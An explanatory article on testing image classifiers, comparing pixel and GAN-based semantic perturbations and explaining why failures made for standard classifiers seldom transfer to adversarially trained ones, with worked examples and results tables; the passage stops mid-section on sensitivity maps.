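# Testing adversarially robust classifiers on inputs made for non-robust ones: what the transfer of failures shows

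## What does it mean to test one classifier on inputs made for another?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "castle" or "goldfish". Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on labelled pictures. Engineers look for weaknesses in a classifier by searching for pictures it labels wrongly. They usually search for these pictures using one classifier, the source classifier, but they can then test the results on another, the receiving classifier. If the receiving classifier also mislabels the pictures, researchers say the failures transfer.

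The two classifiers may have been trained differently. A standard classifier is trained only for accuracy on ordinary pictures, while a robust classifier is trained to keep its answer under small, worst-case changes to the pixels. What a transferred failure means depends a good deal on which kind of classifier the inputs were made for and which kind is tested on them.

### Failing tests and faults

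For each picture, a classifier outputs one confidence value per label, which means 1,000 values on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs. The last step of the calculation is typically a softmax, a function that makes the confidences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier predicts the label with the highest confidence. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) define a test as failing when the prediction differs from the correct label, so a narrow mistake counts the same as a confident one.

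A fault, the underlying defect that makes tests fail, is harder to identify. In handwritten software, a programmer can usually trace a failing test to a wrong line, correct it and rerun the test. A trained network has no such line, because a single parameter need not have a meaning that a person can read. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difference in terms of control logic, which is explicit in conventional software and implicit in a network's parameters. Engineers can address a network's faults only by retraining it, as *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out.

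Researchers do not agree on what "fault" means. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) prefers the term "bug" and applies it to any imperfection that makes a system depart from its required behaviour, whether in the data, the learning program or the software framework. *TopoMap* (2025) cites a narrower definition, under which a fault must come from a human mistake during development or training. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) defines faults as distinct root causes of failures. It estimates the number of faults by extracting visual features from the failing pictures, grouping similar pictures into clusters and counting each cluster as one fault. The count is approximate, but it avoids the common error of assuming that a method that finds more failing pictures has found more faults, since one fault can produce many failures.

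In their 2021 study, Dunn and colleagues use a more practical test, in which two failures share a fault if one fix would cure both. For example, they deliberately trained a network to label a building a palace if the sky was clear and a castle if it was cloudy. Such a network may fail on many pictures of castles in sunshine, but all these failures have the same fault, which retraining on unbiased pictures could plausibly remove. The cause is rarely so easy to identify in networks that weren't deliberately biased.

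### The test oracle problem

To know that a test has failed, a tester needs the correct label. Software engineers call whatever supplies the right answer a test oracle, and Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for automated testing in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. When no other oracle is available, a person has to judge each output, which is slow and expensive. Image classifiers are especially awkward to test because, if a reliable automatic oracle for images existed, there would be little reason to train a classifier.

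Testers usually get around this problem by starting from a seed, a picture whose label is already known, and altering it slightly, or in some other way that should preserve the label. A perturbation function turns the seed into new pictures, and a similarity constraint limits how much the function may change it. Within that limit, the tester assumes that an altered picture of a castle is still a picture of a castle, and counts any other prediction as a failure without needing a person to check the picture.

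Altering a picture can change what it shows so much that its original label no longer fits, and then the classifier's "failure" may be a reasonable answer. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) treats inputs as invalid when human experts cannot confidently recognise and label them. In tests of *DILLEMA* (2025), a method that alters pictures using language models and image generators, human assessors found that 299 out of 300 altered ImageNet pictures had kept their label. But they judged only 82.7% of the pictures that the classifier got wrong to be valid. A search for failures tends to collect doubtful pictures, so the validity rate for all generated pictures overstates the rate for the failing ones.

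### Pixel perturbations and semantic perturbations

A pixel perturbation adds a separate small number to each pixel value. The tester fixes a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and measures the size of the whole change with a norm. Two norms dominate the field:

- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance between two pictures.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many other values change with it.

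In a picture with four pixel values between 0 and 1, changing the values by +0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0 gives an L2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and an L-infinity norm of 0.04. Changing all four by +0.03 gives an L2 norm of 0.06 and an L-infinity norm of 0.03. The first change is smaller by L2 but larger by L-infinity, so a classifier that withstands changes limited by one norm may not withstand changes limited by the other. The gap between the two norms can grow with the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.016 but an L2 norm of about 6.1.

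Budgets are written as fractions of 255 because image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so 4/255 means four levels. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, it uses 8/255, or 0.5 in the L2 norm. These values come from earlier work, where researchers chose them so that the true label should not change. Dunn and colleagues, in their 2021 study, give larger budgets as typical for ImageNet, 16/255 and an L2 norm of 3.

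A semantic perturbation changes something that a person would describe in words, such as the shape, position, colour or texture of an object. In early versions, testers hand-coded the change, for example by rotating the picture, shifting its colours or adding artificial fog. Later methods make the change inside a generative model, a network that produces pictures from random numbers. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) alter the values that pass between the layers of such a model as it generates a picture. Changes in early layers affect coarse features, such as a building's shape, and changes in later layers affect fine ones, such as a brick's texture. In one of their pictures, a volcano gains a darker sky and a stream of lava, and the classifier's answer changes from "volcano" to "goldfish".

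The budget for such a change limits the alteration inside the generative model but not the change in the pixels, which can be enormous. If a dog moves a little to the left on a lawn, many pixel values change but the correct label stays the same. However, it is less certain that a generated test keeps the label of its seed. Dunn and colleagues (2021) cite human checks in which people judged that about 80% of the generated tests had done so.

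### Searching for failures, and training against them

Random changes within a small budget seldom fool a good classifier, so testers use the classifier's own gradients. They first define a loss, a number that is high when the classifier has little confidence in the correct label. The gradient then gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss. The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both testing and training. For an L-infinity budget it runs as follows:

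1. Start from the seed, usually after a small random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that has left the budget back to its edge (the "projection"), and repeat from the second step.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 or 20 steps of 2 brightness levels each, within a limit of 8 levels. A semantic search can use the same principle by following the gradient back through the classifier into the generative model, where it indicates which internal values to change.

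The search can be for any wrong label or for a particular one. In 2021, Dunn and colleagues used a strict version called the confident targeted test, in which the classifier fails only if its confidence in the chosen wrong label exceeds its confidence in every other label by a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, an image of a castle meant to be labelled "palace" causes a failure if the confidence in "palace" is more than 0.1 above the next highest.

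Adversarial training puts this search inside the training procedure. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small on labelled pictures (x, y). Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the worst loss that any permitted change δ could cause:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The tester solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging change to a picture while the network stays fixed, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding a network for which even that change does little harm. In practice, training alternates between the two. PGD perturbs a batch of training pictures against the current network, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to classify the perturbed pictures correctly, and PGD then perturbs the next batch against the adjusted network. The formula covers only changes within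 the budget, so only experiments can show whether a network trained this way copes with a rotated picture or a dog that has moved.

### Direct and transferred tests

A direct test is an input found by searching against the classifier being evaluated, with access to its gradients. Security researchers call this the white-box setting. A transferred test is an input found by searching against a different classifier, and the search doesn't use the gradients or answers of the classifier being evaluated. Transferred accuracy is the share of transferred tests that the evaluated classifier labels correctly.

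Researchers were surprised early on to find that failures transfer at all. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that pictures made to fool one network tended to remain hard for networks with different settings. This was true even for networks trained on entirely separate data, though the pictures lost much of their effect on them.

Direct and transferred tests can give very different results for the same network and perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the robust network trained by Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. On direct tests, its accuracy fell to 50.0% with a 7-step search and 45.8% with a 20-step search. When the 7-step search ran against an independently trained copy instead, the original network's accuracy was 64.2%. When it ran against a copy with only standard training, accuracy was 86.0%, close to the figure for unaltered pictures.

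The source and the receiver can each be robust or non-robust, which gives four combinations. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested all four on ImageNet, using 2,000 seed images, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and a variant of PGD designed to transfer well. Each figure below is the receiver's accuracy on the transferred inputs, averaged over 32 pairs of networks, so a lower figure means more failures carried over.

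| Source classifier | Standard receiving classifier | Robust receiving classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Robust classifiers withstood tests from standard sources better than standard classifiers did, but they did worse against tests from robust sources. A classifier's resistance to transferred tests therefore depends on the source and can't be expressed as a single number. The table contains no direct tests, in which the source and receiver are the same network.

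The exact figures should be treated with some caution. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that a budget as large as 16/255 can degrade an image enough to lower the accuracy of many classifiers, even if they share no weakness, and they prefer 4/255 as the main setting. The pattern also varies between experiments. Croce and colleagues, using the models from their leaderboard, found that failures transferred poorly from robust to standard classifiers, whereas Awad and colleagues found that inputs made for robust classifiers were more effective against both robust and standard ones.

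One reason to test a robust classifier on inputs made for a standard one is to measure the robust classifier's accuracy under the worst change within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that any search gives only an upper bound on this accuracy, since a stronger search might find failures that a weaker one missed. Transferred tests can leave that bound very loose. Mądry and colleagues, for example, measured 86.0% accuracy on transferred inputs but 45.8% on inputs made for the robust classifier itself. Direct tests usually tighten the bound, although they can also mislead when there is gradient masking, where a model's gradients point the search in unhelpful directions.

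The other purpose is to find out whether two methods of making tests uncover the same faults. Dunn and colleagues used transfer this way in 2021 to compare pixel tests with semantic ones. The robust classifier is treated as a partly repaired version of the standard one, since adversarial training partially fixes the sensitivity to pixel changes. If both sets of failures came from the same faults, the fix should reduce both to a similar degree. The comparison relies on the difference between the robust classifier's accuracies on the two sets of transferred tests, so neither accuracy has to be a good estimate of how robust that classifier is.

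## What happened when tests made for standard classifiers were run on robust ones?

In 2021, Dunn and colleagues ran tests made for standard classifiers on two robust ones, and found that the robust classifiers did better on the pixel tests than on the semantic tests. They took this as evidence that the two kinds of test find different faults. They made the semantic tests the same way as in their earlier experiments, in which they planted faults in networks and tried to detect them, searched for failures in a leading classifier they had not altered, and measured the pixel distance between the semantic tests and their seeds.

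### How the method makes a semantic test

The pictures come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained together. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real ones. As the discriminator gets better at detecting differences, the generator learns to remove them. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label, so a tester can request a picture of a castle from the trained generator. Dunn and colleagues used BigGAN, a conditional GAN trained on ImageNet, to make pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. The requested label serves as the test oracle, so no one has to label the pictures by hand.

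A generator builds its picture in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before it and passes a new list to the next. BigGAN's generator has 18 layers. Dunn and colleagues changed the activations only in the first six, which mainly control coarse features. If gᵢ is one of these layers and a is its input, the altered layer computes

gᵢ′(a) = gᵢ(a) + pᵢ

where pᵢ is a list of numbers that the search can adjust. The later layers then turn the changed activations into a picture as usual.

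The search for one test runs as follows:

1. Choose a correct label, such as "castle", and a wrong target label, such as "palace".
2. Generate a castle from random numbers, and discard it if the classifier does not label it "castle". The picture that remains is the seed.
3. Set all the perturbations p to zero.
4. Run the picture through the classifier and compute the loss.
5. Follow the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and into the generator, and adjust p slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
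6. Generate the picture again with the new p, and repeat from step 4 until the loss falls below zero.

The loss for a picture x with target label t is

L(p) = [highest confidence in any label other than t] − [confidence in t] + c

where c is the margin by which the wrong label has to win. Suppose that c is 0.1 and that the classifier's confidence is 0.7 in "castle" and 0.2 in "palace". The loss is then 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the search later reaches a picture with 0.3 for "castle" and 0.6 for "palace", the loss is −0.2 and the search stops. Dunn and colleagues needed 0.8 minutes on average to find a test.

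The loss does not penalise a change that turns the castle into a real palace, so the method relies on keeping p small. The size of p is the L2 norm of all the changes to the activations, joined into one list. In the 2020 paper that introduced the method, Dunn and colleagues scaled each change by how much that activation normally varies, because a change of 0.5 matters more for a value that barely varies than for one that ranges widely. They also capped the size of p, starting at 1 and then multiplying the cap by 1.03 and adding 0.1 after every step. The cap reaches about 80 after 100 steps, a typical length for a search. Starting the cap low and raising it slowly makes the search more likely to find a small change before it can reach a large one.

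### Do the tests keep their labels?

The estimate that about 80% of the tests keep their seed's label comes from the 2020 experiments, in which five people judged each picture and the majority decided. The judges first looked at the unaltered seeds and rejected an average of 53 out of 192 because the picture did not show what BigGAN was supposed to draw. They then judged altered pictures only for the seeds they had accepted. The 80% therefore seems to leave out the generator's own errors, which affected more than a quarter of the seeds. In 2021, Dunn and colleagues wrote that the same experiments showed that the generator consistently drew the requested object, which is a generous interpretation given that rejection rate.

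Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked the method independently. They used it to make 20 tests for an ImageNet classifier, all starting from pictures of pizza, and showed each test to two people. Both said that every picture was valid and still showed a pizza. If the true rate were 80%, all 20 tests would succeed only about 1% of the time, so the rate for pizzas is probably higher. However, the tests covered only one class, and a pizza may be easier to recognise than most objects.

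The results were much worse for digits. Riccio and Tonella made 100 tests from the digit 5 for each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Among the pictures on which both assessors agreed, 99% of the MNIST tests and 81% of the SVHN tests were valid, but only 54% of the valid MNIST tests and 46% of the valid SVHN tests still showed a 5. Many of the others were good pictures of another digit, which the classifier may have labelled correctly. These results do not apply directly to the 2021 transfer experiment, which used ImageNet, but they show that a valid picture can easily have the wrong label.

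### Planted faults and natural ones

Dunn and colleagues first tested the method on faults they had created. They put together several hundred ImageNet pictures for each of eight networks, sometimes with deliberately wrong labels, so that an irrelevant feature would separate two classes. One was the network that told castles from palaces by the sky. After training the networks, they checked that each did well on new pictures with the same bias and badly on pictures with the opposite bias. They then made 200 tests per network, half in each direction, and compared every test with its seed by eye.

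In the castle and palace network, the sky visibly changed in the direction that revealed the fault in 67% of the tests that started from a palace and 73% of those that started from a castle. The search had no information about the planted feature and only looked for confident failures. The rates for the other networks varied widely. The fault was visible in 94% and 88% of tests on a network that told alps from volcanoes by the strength of the colours, but in only 21% and 9% of tests on one that told screwdrivers from ballpoint pens by the direction of their slope.

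Dunn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low rates. A network may have learned a different feature that happened to accompany the intended one, or BigGAN may be bad at drawing the necessary change. For example, tests often removed the leaves around an orange but seldom added them around a lemon, probably because BigGAN rarely draws lemons with leaves. The authors judged the pictures themselves and acknowledge that this was somewhat subjective. They put the detection rate of existing methods at 0%, reasoning that a nearly invisible change to the pixels cannot reveal a fault that depends on a visible feature.

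They then tested an unaltered EfficientNet-B4, from what was then the most accurate family of ImageNet classifiers, and found at least 200 failing tests for each of the same pairs of labels. These tests showed that the classifier had faults, but did not identify them or point to a simple explanation such as the sky. A classifier need not use features that make sense to a person. It may, for example, recognise a lion by the texture of its fur rather than by its legs, which are often out of view.

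### How far the tests lie from their seeds in pixels

A pixel search can only produce pictures within its budget, so Dunn and colleagues checked whether their semantic tests lay inside the usual budgets for ImageNet. They compared each of 1,000 seeds with its finished test. All 1,000 tests lay well outside both the L2 budget of 3 and the L-infinity budget of 16/255.

An L2 budget of 3 is small for a whole picture. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it would let a pixel search change each value by about two brightness levels out of 255. The L-infinity distances of the semantic tests clustered around 1.0, the largest possible value, because at least one pixel value often went from one end of the scale to the other. A pixel search with an L-infinity budget of 1.0 could replace the seed with any picture.

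The measurement shows that a pixel search within these budgets could not have produced the same tests from the same seeds. Dunn and colleagues conclude that such a search could not have found the planted faults, because those faults involve visible features. In EfficientNet-B4, however, a pixel search might have found the same faults through other pictures, since two very different pictures can fail because of the same fault. They ran the transfer experiment to test this possibility.

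### The four classifiers in the transfer experiment

Dunn and colleagues made pixel tests and semantic tests for each of the two source classifiers, EfficientNet-B4 and a standard ResNet-50, a widely used network design from 2015. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, EfficientNet-B4 is 85.16% accurate and the ResNet-50 is 76.15% accurate.

The two receiving classifiers were also ResNet-50s, but other researchers had put them through adversarial training. One comes from MadryLab's *robustness*, a software library that Logan Engstrom and colleagues released in 2019. They trained it with PGD within an L2 budget of 3. It labels 57.90% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 35.16% when a direct PGD search attacks it with the same budget. (The 2020 paper by Dunn and colleagues prints the budget as 0.3, but the accuracy it gives matches the library's figure for 3.)

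The other receiving classifier comes from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which speeds up adversarial training by replacing the many steps of PGD with a single large one. For each training picture, the method starts with a random change within the budget, moves every pixel value by 1.25 times the budget in the direction that raises the loss, and then clips any change that exceeds the budget. The L-infinity budget for this classifier is 4/255, so the step is 5/255. Training on ImageNet took about 12 hours on four graphics cards.

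Training against such a weak search can go wrong. When Wong and colleagues left out the random start on CIFAR-10, their network scored 85.18% on ordinary pictures and 0% under PGD. They call this "catastrophic overfitting", because the network resists only the narrow set of changes used in training. Their ImageNet classifier does not have this problem. It labels 55.45% of ordinary photographs correctly, 30.28% under a direct 50-step PGD search, and 30.18% when that search restarts ten times from different random points. Dunn and colleagues round its robustness to 31% in the 2021 paper, slightly above the original figure.

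Under the same kinds of direct search, MadryLab measured the standard ResNet-50's accuracy at 0.13% for an L2 budget of 3 and 0.04% for an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Adversarial training, the partial fix on which the comparison depends, raised this accuracy from almost zero to about a third but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by roughly 20 percentage points.

### The results

Dunn and colleagues ran the finished tests on the two robust classifiers without further search. The table shows the share of tests that each labelled correctly.

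| Source classifier | Robust receiving classifier | Pixel tests | Semantic tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | L2-trained (MadryLab) | 56% | 27% | 29 points |
| EfficientNet-B4 | L-infinity-trained (Wong and colleagues) | 53% | 24% | 29 points |
| Standard ResNet-50 | L2-trained (MadryLab) | 36% | 25% | 11 points |
| Standard ResNet-50 | L-infinity-trained (Wong and colleagues) | 32% | 22% | 10 points |

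Every test input had already made its source classifier fail, so the source classifier's accuracy on each set is 0%. A failure carried over if the robust classifier gave any wrong label, whether or not it was the target label. For example, if an image of a castle was altered so that EfficientNet-B4 labelled it "palace", the failure would also carry over if the robust classifier labelled it "church".

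In all four comparisons, the robust classifiers were more accurate on the pixel tests than on the semantic tests. The gap was almost the same for both robust classifiers, although they were trained with different methods and norms. It depended much more on which standard classifier the tests were made for. Accuracy on the pixel tests was 20 or 21 points lower when they were made for ResNet-50 rather than EfficientNet-B4, but accuracy on the semantic tests was only 2 points lower.

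Dunn and colleagues say that the tests made for the ResNet-50 transferred "slightly better", which they attribute to the robust classifiers also being ResNet-50s. "Slightly better" fits the semantic tests but understates the difference in the pixel tests. About two thirds of the pixel tests made for the ResNet-50 fooled the robust classifiers, whereas most of those made for EfficientNet-B4 did not.

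The L2-trained robust classifier scored 57.90% on ordinary photographs and 56% on the pixel tests made for EfficientNet-B4, and the L-infinity-trained one scored 55.45% and 53%. The pixel changes that had fooled EfficientNet-B4 therefore seem to have reduced the robust classifiers' accuracy only slightly. This comparison is approximate because the tests did not start from a random sample of photographs.

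The description of the transfer experiment omits two details that would help readers interpret the table: the number of tests behind each percentage and the budget for the pixel tests. If each figure came from 100 tests, chance could plausibly produce a gap of 10 points, but not one of 29. With 1,000 tests per figure, even the 10-point gap would be far too large for chance. The budget matters because a larger one generally makes the tests harder. In direct tests by MadryLab, for instance, the L2-trained classifier's accuracy fell from 54.42% at a budget of 0.5 to 35.16% at a budget of 3. The program is public, in *Software Artifact for Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), so other researchers can run the method themselves.

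### What Dunn and colleagues concluded

Dunn and colleagues conclude that pixel tests and semantic tests must reveal different kinds of faults. They argue that if the faults were the same, adversarial training would help against both kinds of test and "the accuracies of the transferred test cases would be similar", but they are not.

Dunn and colleagues also considered whether the gap arose because a pixel search might stop as soon as the source classifier gives a wrong answer. Such a narrow failure could easily disappear on any other classifier, robust or not. To guard against this, they used confident targeted tests for both kinds of change, so every test had fooled its source classifier by a set margin.

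The same group had tested robust classifiers directly against semantic changes in 2020 and found that adversarial training was harmful against coarse changes, but the argument does not require such a test.

Dunn and colleagues word their conclusion differently in different parts of the 2021 paper. They introduce the experiment as demonstrating that the faults found by the two methods are "disjoint", meaning that they have none in common. After presenting the results, they write that the semantic tests must be detecting different kinds of faults, but in the table's caption they write only that the higher accuracies on pixel tests suggest this. "Disjoint" is the strongest claim, because two methods could find mostly different faults and still share some.

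## Why do pixel tests made on a standard classifier seldom fool a robust one?

In the 2021 experiment, the two robust classifiers labelled the pixel tests made for EfficientNet-B4 almost as accurately as ordinary photographs. Dunn and colleagues suggested that adversarial training had removed the faults that those tests exploit. Research on why failures transfer largely supports this, and also explains why robust classifiers still fail on other pixel changes of the same size.

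### How two gradients decide whether a failure transfers

A pixel search follows the source classifier's gradient, so the change it finds harms the receiving classifier only if that classifier is sensitive to the same change. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put this into a formula. Let s be the gradient of the source classifier's loss at the seed, and r the gradient of the receiving classifier's loss. Each is a list with one number per pixel value. To a first approximation, a small change δ raises the receiving classifier's loss by

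r · δ = r₁δ₁ + r₂δ₂ + …

The tester chooses δ from s alone. With an L2 budget of ε, the change that does the source classifier the most harm has length ε and points in the direction of s. Substituting this change gives

rise in the receiving classifier's loss ≈ ε × ‖r‖ × cos θ

where ‖r‖ is the L2 norm of r and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the change would help the receiving classifier. In a direct test, s and r are the same gradient, so the cosine is 1 and the rise reaches its maximum of ε × ‖r‖.

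Transfer therefore depends on how well the gradients align and on how large the receiving classifier's gradient is. The same holds for an L-infinity budget, where the search moves every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of s. The receiving classifier's loss then rises most if r has the same signs as s wherever r is large.

The approximation works best for small changes and for classifiers whose gradients vary little between nearby pictures. Even when the loss rises, the classifier may still choose the correct label if the rise is too small to overcome its confidence in that label.

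*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) supports the part of the formula about gradient size. The researchers used nine search methods to make tests on several networks, some adversarially trained. Tests tended to transfer better when the receiving network had a larger gradient at them, whichever method produced them. However, Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient sizes are only comparable between models that use the same learning algorithm.

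### An example with two pixel values

Suppose that a picture has only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, measured from mid-grey so that they can be negative. Two classifiers each compute a score and answer "castle" if it is positive and "palace" if it is negative:

standard score = 7x₁ + 24x₂

robust score = 5x₁

The standard classifier depends mainly on x₂, which the robust one ignores. The seed is a castle with x₁ = 0.08 and x₂ = 0.03, and both classifiers label it correctly. If the loss for a castle is minus the score, the gradient is (−7, −24) for the standard classifier and (−5, 0) for the robust one. The gradients have norms of 25 and 5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 35 / (25 × 5) = 0.28.

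| Test made for | L2 budget | Change to (x₁, x₂) | Standard score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (unaltered seed) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| Standard classifier | 0.1 | (−0.028, −0.096) | −1.22 | 0.26 |
| Robust classifier | 0.1 | (−0.100, 0) | 0.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard classifier | 0.2 | (−0.056, −0.192) | −3.72 | 0.12 |
| Robust classifier | 0.2 | (−0.200, 0) | −0.12 | −0.60 |

With a budget of 0.1, the test made for the standard classifier easily fools that classifier but lowers the robust classifier's score by only 0.14. The search uses nearly all of its budget on x₂, to which the robust classifier is not sensitive. A test made directly for the robust classifier with the same budget lowers its score by 0.50, enough to change its answer to "palace".

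Although the cosine is the same in both directions, the effect on the loss differs. A test made for the robust classifier lowers the standard classifier's score by 0.70, five times as much as a test made for the standard classifier lowers the robust classifier's score, because the standard classifier's gradient is five times as large. At a budget of 0.1, this drop is still too small to overcome the standard classifier's higher starting score. At twice that budget, the test made for the robust classifier fools the standard one, but the test made for the standard classifier still does not fool the robust one.

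### Fragile features

The example assumes that the standard classifier depends on a value that the robust one ignores. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why real classifiers might differ in this way. It defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every picture. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust, or fragile.

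Standard training rewards a classifier for using any feature that helps it predict the label, however fragile. Adversarial training penalises reliance on fragile features, because the training procedure searches for changes to the input that can make those features indicate a wrong label.

To show that fragile features predict labels, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They changed each picture slightly so that a standard classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A slightly changed picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers only on these pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, the new classifiers scored 63.3% when they chose the wrong labels at random. In a stricter version, every picture of a given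 class received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

This may explain why failures transfer between standard classifiers. Classifiers trained on similar pictures are likely to pick up similar fragile features, so a change that exploits these features in one classifier will exploit them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the stricter set, made with a ResNet-50. When given standard training instead, the designs that had learned most from this set also failed most often on tests transferred from the ResNet-50.

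They also worked out what adversarial training does in a simple mathematical model, where the pictures in each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. As the training budget grows, the trained classifier treats the fragile directions as if they were noisier than they are, and gives them less weight. In the two-value example, this means lowering the weight on x₂ from 24 towards zero. The classifier loses useful information, which fits the lower accuracy of robust classifiers on ordinary photographs.

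Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial failure arises this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed changes that fool a classifier without using such fragile features. As the account would predict, those changes did not transfer, and a classifier trained on them did not learn to label ordinary pictures.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) asked what fragile features respond to. These features could respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to anything a person would notice, or to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, which a classifier can use without recognising the whole animal. Springer and colleagues called features of the second kind "entangled" with robust ones.

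In one study, researchers trained classifiers on wrongly labelled pictures like those of Ilyas and colleagues, so that only fragile features were useful. They then tested the classifiers on pictures altered so that only the features of a robust classifier predicted the label. If the fragile features had been unrelated to the robust ones, the classifiers should have done no better than chance. With random wrong labels, they scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10. With stricter labels, they scored only 11% to 14%, barely above chance, but on a nine-class version of ImageNet they scored 22% to 24%, about twice the chance rate. At least some fragile features therefore seem to belong to the same patterns that robust classifiers use.

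If so, a test made for a standard classifier may change the whiskers and leave the cat's shape intact. A robust classifier that relies on the shape would not be fooled. A test made for the robust classifier has to disturb the larger pattern, and may also alter the smaller parts.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so a small change to the input can disturb many of them at once. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that correlations in the data shape these overlaps, which would explain why the same changes work on different networks.

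This account complements the one based on fragile features. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer features to represent and therefore less overlap. In an experiment on artificial data, where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those. This is unusually direct evidence that robust classifiers learn to ignore fragile features, although researchers don't know in advance which features in photographs are fragile.

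### Measurements on a matched pair of classifiers

Wang and colleagues measured transfer between a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one, using 500 ImageNet-style pictures that all the compared classifiers labelled correctly when unaltered. They made the tests with a 10-step PGD search for any wrong label, within an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Tests made for the standard ResNet-50 fooled it every time, but fooled the robust classifier on only 2 pictures (0.4%). Tests made for the robust classifier fooled it on 161 pictures (32.2%) and fooled the standard one on 5.6% of pictures.

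Plain PGD is not designed to produce tests that transfer, so a method designed for that might have succeeded more often. Wang and colleagues also tried six such methods, all developed by other researchers. The tests these methods made for a standard ResNet-50 succeeded against the robust one in 0.6% to 2.2% of cases.

Some of the drop is unrelated to robustness. At this budget, plain PGD tests made for the standard ResNet-50 fooled other standard networks in only 2.8% of cases on average. Such tests are closely fitted to their source, so they fool any other classifier far less often, and a robust one less often still.

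Tests transferred better between robust classifiers, even when their designs were quite different. Wang and colleagues compared the robust ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, and with the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. The figures below show the share of tests that fooled the receiving classifier, again with plain PGD and a budget of 4/255.

| Robust source classifier | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-B | Robust ViT-B | Robust Swin-B |
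|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% (direct) | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% (direct) | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% (direct) | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% (direct) |

The average over the twelve transferred combinations is 5.8%. The first column gives the cleanest comparison because every test in it was run on the robust ResNet-50. Tests made for three robust classifiers of other designs fooled it in about 7% of cases, while tests made for a standard ResNet-50 fooled it in 0.4%. The tests from other robust classifiers were still far weaker than direct tests, so robust classifiers share only some of their sensitivities.

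To see where that shared sensitivity lies, Wang and colleagues drew what they call adversarial sensitivity maps. They computed each classifier's gradient for a picture and marked each pixel value +1 or −1 according to the gradient's sign, or 0 if the gradient's magnitude was below a threshold. They measured how well two classifiers' maps agreed using the cosine of the angle between them, averaged over 100 pictures.

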